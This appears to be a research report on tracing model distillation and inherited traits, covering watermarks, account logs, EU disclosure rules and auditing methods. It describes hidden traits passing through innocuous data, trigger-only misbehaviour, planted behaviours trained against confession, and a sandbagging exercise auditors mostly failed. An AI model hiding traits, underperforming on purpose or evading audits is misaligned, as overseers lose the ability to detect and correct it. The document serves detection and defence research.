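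A developer who uses another company's model only as a judge never trains on its text, so a text watermark leaves no trace. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Radioactive Feedback*, put the watermark in the judge's scores instead. The judge scored answers out of 100. If an answer was good enough, the judge added five points for following a secretly preferred convention, such as double quotation marks in code, and subtracted five for following the alternative. Reinforcement learning then made the preferred convention more common in the student's answers.

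The mark could also be a preference for one way of solving a problem over another. When four such preferences were used together, the test detected all eight marked students across two settings. Each scored higher than all 100 unmarked reference models, and none of 40 models from other families crossed the detection threshold. The marked students performed about as well on their tasks as students trained with ordinary grades.

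This experiment adds to the evidence that a student model can pick up a judge model's habits, in this case when the two come from different model families. Honest customers would also receive the altered grades, and two equally good answers could be graded ten points apart because of their quotation marks.

### Making outputs traceable or less useful for training

Some methods alter a teacher's outputs to affect its students. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposes choosing tokens that have high probability under the teacher but would make a student trained on them perform worse. To find such tokens, the provider estimates how training on each one would change a stand-in for the student.

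The teacher's own answers get worse too. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested three strengths of defense, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to normal. They judge that even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service. Further training can also undo the intended harm to the student.

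A related method tries to identify students instead of harming them. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, start from the green-list watermark but concentrate it on tokens that a student is likely to learn. Let $q_t$ be the probability that a stand-in student gives token $t$, and let $L$ be the total probability it gives to green tokens. The adjustment to the teacher's score for $t$ is proportional to

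$$\Delta_t=q_t\,\big(\mathbf{1}[t\text{ is green}]-L\big)$$

where the bracketed indicator is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. Suppose the stand-in gives two green tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 and a red token 0.3, so $L$ is 0.7. The adjustments are +0.18, +0.03 and −0.21. An ordinary watermark would raise both green tokens equally, including the unlikely one, which is more apt to be a mistake.

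To test a suspect, the provider measures the average probability $g$ that it gives to green tokens in $n$ different contexts. If $g$ is above $\gamma$, a cautious p-value is

$$p=e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

If $g$ is 0.52 instead of 0.50, the p-value is 0.45 with 1,000 contexts and 0.0003 with 10,000. Detecting a weak mark therefore requires many queries, especially if the provider can sample the suspect model's tokens but can't read its probabilities.

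Xu and colleagues tested this on school mathematics. In the most realistic version, the student had a different architecture from the stand-in, and the testers could only sample its text and didn't use its actual training examples. Their method detected 55% of marked students without flagging any of 100 unmarked ones, compared with 24% for the ordinary green-list watermark. With only 100 unmarked students tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%.

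At that setting, the teacher solved only 67% of the problems, compared with about 80% at a weaker one. Stronger settings led to more mistakes and repetition. Xu and colleagues therefore expect providers to alter outputs only when they suspect distillation. This would spare most users, but a legitimate customer who sends many similar requests, such as a researcher testing a model, could get worse answers without knowing why.

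Watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities reduce answer quality much less. In blind comparisons of 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages, people preferred TextSeal's marked answer 643 times and the unmarked one 620 times, with no clear preference in the rest. Average accuracy on 12 tests barely changed, though coding scores were about two points lower, apparently because of minor formatting omissions. Sander and colleagues acknowledge that their watermark makes repeated answers to the same prompt more alike. That could bother someone who asks for ten ideas and chooses the best.

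### What account logs show

A provider can also try to spot distillation while it is happening. Anthropic says it has built classifiers that look for signs of distillation in requests, such as attempts to make Claude write out reasoning that could serve as training data. A single prompt may look ordinary, but the company becomes suspicious when coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

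Linking the accounts to a company requires other evidence. Anthropic says that accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. For Moonshot, it matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior staff, and for MiniMax, it compared the timing of requests with that company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

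This evidence could establish who collected Claude's answers, when, and on what subjects, but not what happened to them afterwards. A company might train on the answers, use them to compare Claude with its own model, or discard them because they were no better than what it already had. A provider's logs also don't cover answers that a developer took from a public dataset or a web crawl.

A provider has good reason not to publish its logs, because they contain customers' prompts and could reveal how it detects abuse. A court or regulator might obtain them, but a researcher normally can't.

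### What developers have to disclose

The developer of a student model usually knows which teacher models it used, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025), this duty began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

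The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for disclosing training content, which it calls a "common minimal baseline". The section on synthetic data covers text that developers generated or had generated for training, and requires them to name any general-purpose models on the market that produced it. In a separate field, developers that modified an existing model must name that model and link to its summary if available. This field could be especially useful for tracing hidden traits, which pass mainly between models with the same starting weights.

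The summary is much less detailed than NVIDIA's technical reports. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the required detail varies by type of source to protect trade secrets, and that developers give the amount of text only within broad ranges. A reader might therefore learn that a certain teacher model contributed, but not whether it wrote 1% of the text or 40%. Developers also can't name the model that wrote a crawled page if they didn't recognise the page as model-written.

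The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits companies that choose to sign it to keeping a more detailed record, including the models and methods they used to generate synthetic data. The Commission's *Model Documentation Form* for this record is meant for regulators and for companies that build on the model, not for the public. Those companies should receive their part without asking, but regulators see theirs only after the EU's AI Office requests it and states a legal basis and purpose.

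Many open-weight developers also publish records on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. A model's page there can name its base model and training datasets, but developers are largely free to leave those fields blank. Finding the teacher may also take several steps. For example, someone looking for the teacher of the German model Soofi S would have to trace its data to NVIDIA's releases and from there to Qwen.

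### Who holds the evidence

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The teacher's provider, which has the key | The student probably learned from marked outputs | Who collected them, and whether they came from the provider or the web |
| Account logs | The teacher's provider | Which accounts requested which outputs | Whether anyone trained on them |
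| Disclosure | The student's developer, and sometimes regulators | Which teachers and base models the developer reports | Whether the list is complete |

A provider can use its logs to run the watermark test on the exact answers a suspect company received, instead of on similar text. Xu and colleagues found much stronger signals when they tested student models on the models' actual training examples. A positive result would link the collected answers to the finished model, though the company might have obtained copies of the same text elsewhere.

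Disclosure records are the easiest evidence to obtain, and they are convincing when a developer admits to using a competitor's model. They are least reliable in the cases that matter most, because a developer that broke a provider's terms has a reason to omit the teacher model. Regulators with access to both the developer's records and the provider's evidence could compare them.

Anyone independently checking a watermark would need the key, access to the student's predictions and proof that the provider chose the key before testing. Without that proof, the provider could try many keys and report the best result. If it tried 1,000 keys on an unmarked model, the lowest p-value would be expected to be about 0.001.

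## Finding out whether a particular trait was inherited

Evidence that a model was distilled from a certain teacher doesn't establish where a particular trait came from. Suppose a test shows that a company's model learned from a teacher, and both models tend to agree with users' false claims. The teacher may have passed on this habit, but the student could also have picked it up from web text, another teacher or human raters who preferred agreeable answers. Misalignment can also arise without a misaligned teacher. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) produced it through reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning.

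### An experiment with three training sets

Researchers with full access could settle the question by fine-tuning copies of one base model on three sets of answers to the same prompts. The suspected teacher writes the first set. A matched teacher, as similar as possible but without the trait, writes the second, and people write the third. The amount of data and the training settings stay the same. The effect of the teacher's trait is then

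$$\tau=\bar Y_{\text{suspected}}-\bar Y_{\text{matched}}$$

where $\bar Y$ is how often the students show the trait, averaged over several training runs. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Copy of the base model | Agrees with false claims |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 10% |
| Fine-tuned on people's answers | 14% |
| Fine-tuned on the matched teacher's answers | 22% |
| Fine-tuned on the suspected teacher's answers | 34% |

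Only 12 points of the 24-percentage-point rise come from the suspected teacher's trait. Fine-tuning on human answers accounts for 4 points, and the matched teacher's answers add another 8, perhaps because chatbots write more agreeably than people do. With a simple before-and-after comparison, the whole rise would seem to come from the suspected teacher. If the matched teacher's students had also reached 34%, the suspected teacher's flattery would have made no difference, even though its student had learned from its answers.

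The number of runs matters too. If the rate varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 5.7 points, so a 12-point gap could be due to chance. With five runs per teacher, the standard error falls to 2.5 points.

A before-and-after comparison can be badly misleading without a control. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on data designed to make it favour New York City. The model named New York in 75.8% of answers about its favourite place before training and in 3.4% afterwards. A control model trained on ordinary data fell to 0.8%. Compared with the control, the biased data raised the preference slightly, if at all, although the before-and-after comparison suggests that they lowered it.

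The matched teacher is the hardest part to get right. In the laboratory, researchers can create one by changing a prompt. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, gave the same model either an instruction to prefer an animal or a neutral one, and trained students on the output of each. A commercial teacher has no such counterpart. An earlier version might lack the trait, but it would also differ in ability and style, and $\tau$ would include the effects of those differences.

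The researchers should also measure related traits. In 56.4% of the cases that Zhao and Zhong examined, a trait from the same group as the teacher's, such as another shade of green, increased more than the teacher's own trait did. Repeating the experiment with an unrelated base model would help show how the trait reached the student, since visible habits should still pass on but most hidden ones should not.

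### Why outsiders can rarely run it

For a commercial model, the experiment requires the student's weights from just before distillation, the prompts and answers its developer used, and a matched teacher. Developers seldom publish the weights or the training data, and only the teacher's provider is likely to have anything close to a matched teacher. If the teacher is a closed model, the provider's terms may forbid the training runs, and the provider may have withdrawn the version the developer used. Later training can also strengthen or weaken a trait, so a copy whose training stops after distillation may behave differently from the released model.

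Outsiders could run a smaller version of this test where the data are public. NVIDIA names the teacher models behind many of its published datasets, so a university group could replace one teacher's answers with another model's answers to the same prompts, then train small models on each version. This would show whether the data can pass the trait on, but not whether they did so in NVIDIA's own, much larger models.

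The student's developer is in the best position to run the full experiment, and it could do so before release.

### Screening the text before training

Screening the data lets a developer look for a problem before training a model. Content filters search the text for the trait, using keyword lists or another model. In the study by Wang, Xu and colleagues, neither kind of filter found anything in four datasets that had already passed screening by people and models. Yet training on one of these datasets raised the share of answers naming Ronald Reagan as the model's favourite leader from 9.4% to 98.4%.

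Leaving a word out of training doesn't necessarily stop a student model from inheriting a preference for it. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, trained students to match a teacher's probabilities but left the name of the teacher's favourite brand out of the training loss. The students' probability for that name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its original level, because the teacher had also raised the probabilities of similar words. The effect also passed between independently pretrained models. It required access to the teacher's probabilities, so it matters mainly for companies that distil their own or open-weight models.

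Safety screens have the same weakness. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that data can pass a screen and still make a model trained on it misaligned.

### Screening with activations

Other methods look at how the data affect a model's internal activations. Many use persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), computing one starts with a plain description of a trait, such as flattery. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't.

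To screen a dataset, the developer measures how far its answers lie along this vector, compared with the answers the base model would have given:

$$\Delta P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,\tilde y_i)\big]\cdot \hat v$$

Here $h$ is the model's average activation over an answer, $y_i$ is the answer in the dataset, $\tilde y_i$ is the base model's answer to the same prompt $x_i$, and $\hat v$ is the persona vector scaled to length 1. If the dataset's answers average 3.1 along the flattery vector and the base model's answers average 1.9, $\Delta P$ is 1.2, and training would probably push the model towards flattery. The subtraction matters because some prompts invite flattery from any model.

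Wang, Xu and colleagues tried a method that doesn't need a vector for the trait. They averaged the model's activations over the training examples, added a multiple of this average to its activations while it answered test questions, and recorded how the answers changed. This took about a fifth of the computing time of actual training. The predictions for Qwen3-14B were uneven:

| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
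|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method got the direction right in three of four cases, but it would have made the Reagan dataset look only mildly risky. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers tried several multiples and reported the best one. Every training example came from the biased source, and a few such examples in a large ordinary dataset would be harder to find. The method also can't discover a trait by itself, because somebody has to think of asking about favourite leaders.

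Lists of numbers are even harder to screen. Hadley and Gultepe compared the original model's activations on 512 lists that carried an animal preference with those on 512 ordinary lists, and found no sign of the animal. A screen that only projects activations onto a persona vector would probably not flag such data.

### Testing a named trait through prediction loss

Steering can reveal a signal in numbers that activations alone don't show. If a teacher's preference works roughly like a steering vector, as Blank and colleagues argue, then adding that vector to the original model makes it more like the teacher, and it should predict the teacher's numbers better. They measured the relative improvement:

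$$\frac{\ell_{\text{unsteered}}-\ell_{\text{steered}}}{\ell_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss per token. If steering towards owls lowers the loss on a dataset from 0.520 to 0.510, the improvement is 1.9%. A developer would compare this with the result for numbers from a neutral teacher, since a vector might help a little on any list.

Across ten traits, steering reliably improved predictions when the same model had written the data. It also worked between two versions of Ai2's OLMo 3, but not reliably between OLMo and Qwen. The test therefore suits cases where teacher and student are closely related.

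However, the developer has to name the trait first, because calculating the vector requires an instruction that states it, such as "You love owls". A search that covers owls, cats and flattery will miss a preference for a political party. Testing more traits also increases the chance that one of them improves the loss by accident.

### Searching for a trait nobody has named

Hu and colleagues reverse the procedure and search for the instruction that best explains the data. They put 128 adjustable vectors in place of the system prompt and train only those vectors, so that the model predicts the dataset as well as possible. Then they ask the model to state its system prompt in words. They build up the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that most reduce the loss.

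Of 20 system prompts recovered from the number lists of teacher models that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 named the right animal. The average loss was 0.523 with no system prompt, 0.410 with the teacher's real prompt and 0.437 with the recovered ones. Seven other search methods never found a prompt that named the animal, although several lowered the loss with strings of gibberish.

The method also worked on ordinary preference data selected to encourage flattery or misalignment. For nearly every student model, at least one of three attempts produced a prompt from which another model could guess the trait. Attempts on randomly selected data scored close to zero, so false alarms seem rare. But the recovered prompts can include invented details, such as being "very judgmental about carbs" in one from the flattery data. Each biased dataset was also built to carry a single trait, while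 a real dataset might carry several weaker ones.

Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the changes to a student's weights. They have one teacher write several datasets on different tasks and fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each. The tasks change the weights in different ways, but a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change them in much the same way each time. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ is the matrix that describes how the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

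$$\hat u\propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 along the trait's direction, and by 6, 2 and 10 along a skill's direction. The average change is six times larger for the skill. But if the changes along the two directions vary independently, $S^{-1}$ divides each average by the variance of the changes along that direction, which gives 150 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill.

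Egan and colleagues tested this on ten tasks, including number lists, mathematics and news summaries. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the student trained on the tenth. In the cases they report in detail, the animal preference disappeared and the student still did its task. When they pushed a student far along the direction, it mentioned the animal even when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. An investigator could identify a trait this way without first guessing what it was.

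The method always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so somebody has to examine the result. The method would also miss a trait that appears only in some kinds of data. The experiments used one Qwen model, and the teacher and student shared its weights.

### Auditing a model before and after training

An auditor with access to the finished student can give it and its reference model the same behavioural tests. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) automated this in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, using an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent audited eight models with harmful fine-tuning and five with harmless fine-tuning, 20 times each, and gave every model a risk score. The researchers set the score threshold so that at most 1% of the audits of harmless models raised a false alarm.

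| What the agent could use | Harmful models detected |
|---|---|
| Its own questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| All tools, including requests adapted to the training data | 56.2% |

Questioning the models revealed almost nothing on its own, because several of them misbehaved only in response to a special prompt or code. The training data helped mainly by suggesting what to ask. An outsider who suspects distillation can usually only question the model.

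The 56.2% detection rate is less reliable than it looks. It is based on only 100 audits of harmless models, so the threshold allowed just one false alarm. Without the tool for running Python code, the rate at the same threshold fell to 4.2%, but when the researchers allowed 5% false alarms, the two versions detected 59.5% and 60.1%. If one model in a hundred were harmful, only about 36% of the agent's alarms would be correct, even with its best result.

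One of the eight harmful models had learned a hidden trait from a misaligned teacher's number lists, and it had the lowest detection rate. When the agent did flag this model, it was often because the instruction to answer only in numbers looked like an attempt to get around the safeguards.

Auditors should repeat their tests under different system prompts, since a trait can disappear from a student's answers when the prompt changes, as it did in the ten-generation owl experiment by Vo and colleagues. Question format also matters. Students that Egan and colleagues trained on reasoning traces rarely showed the animal preference when asked ordinary questions, but showed it more often when told to reason first.

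Some audits compare the student with control students as well as with the reference model. Madl trained 30 control students from teachers without the trait, then looked for words that had become unusually likely in a suspect student compared with the controls. Students with a hidden preference for a word scored higher than control students 99.9% of the time, and the audit wrongly flagged 6.7% of control students. But none of the four audits Madl tried detected a tendency to agree with false claims. Students acquired this tendency at 63% of the teacher's strength even when the training loss excluded words of agreement and correction. Scans for unusual words can therefore miss the more worrying traits, which affect what a model does in a given situation and not just which words it favours.

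### Comparing the insides of two models

Model diffing compares a fine-tuned model with its base to find out what changed. One version, which *Diff Mining* (2026) describes, exaggerates the change until rare behaviour becomes common. If $z$ is a model's raw score for a token, the auditor generates text with

$$z'=z_{\text{after}}+k\,(z_{\text{after}}-z_{\text{before}})$$

If training raised a word's score from 2.0 to 2.3, a $k$ of 10 raises it to 5.3. This makes the word about 20 times as likely relative to words whose scores didn't change.

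Other versions compare activations or weights. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) extracts the main directions of change at each layer and translates them into ranked lists of words, which an auditor can search for hints of a hidden behaviour. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the comparison to models with different designs, but recommends it only as a first step before more rigorous tests.

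Finding hidden behaviour remains difficult even for specialists. *Diff Mining* recounts an exercise in which auditors had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and they classified only one correctly. Published success rates also depend on how researchers made the test models. Many of the models in *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with planted behaviours, readily admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers added training against confession. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports distinguishing seven of these models from the original Qwen3-14B by briefly training a small part of each model towards the suspected behaviour and seeing how readily it appears. This method, too, works only for a behaviour that the auditor already suspects.

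Finding a direction for flattery inside a student is weak evidence that it inherited the trait, because nearly any language model may have one. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that such directions form early in pretraining and still work after fine-tuning. Movement along the direction during training is better evidence, but some movement is normal. Students that Blank and colleagues trained on a neutral teacher's numbers still had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 to the trait vectors. The difference between a commercial model and its base also reflects everything else the developer did between the two versions. To attribute the movement to one teacher, an auditor would need a third model trained the same way on a matched teacher's answers.
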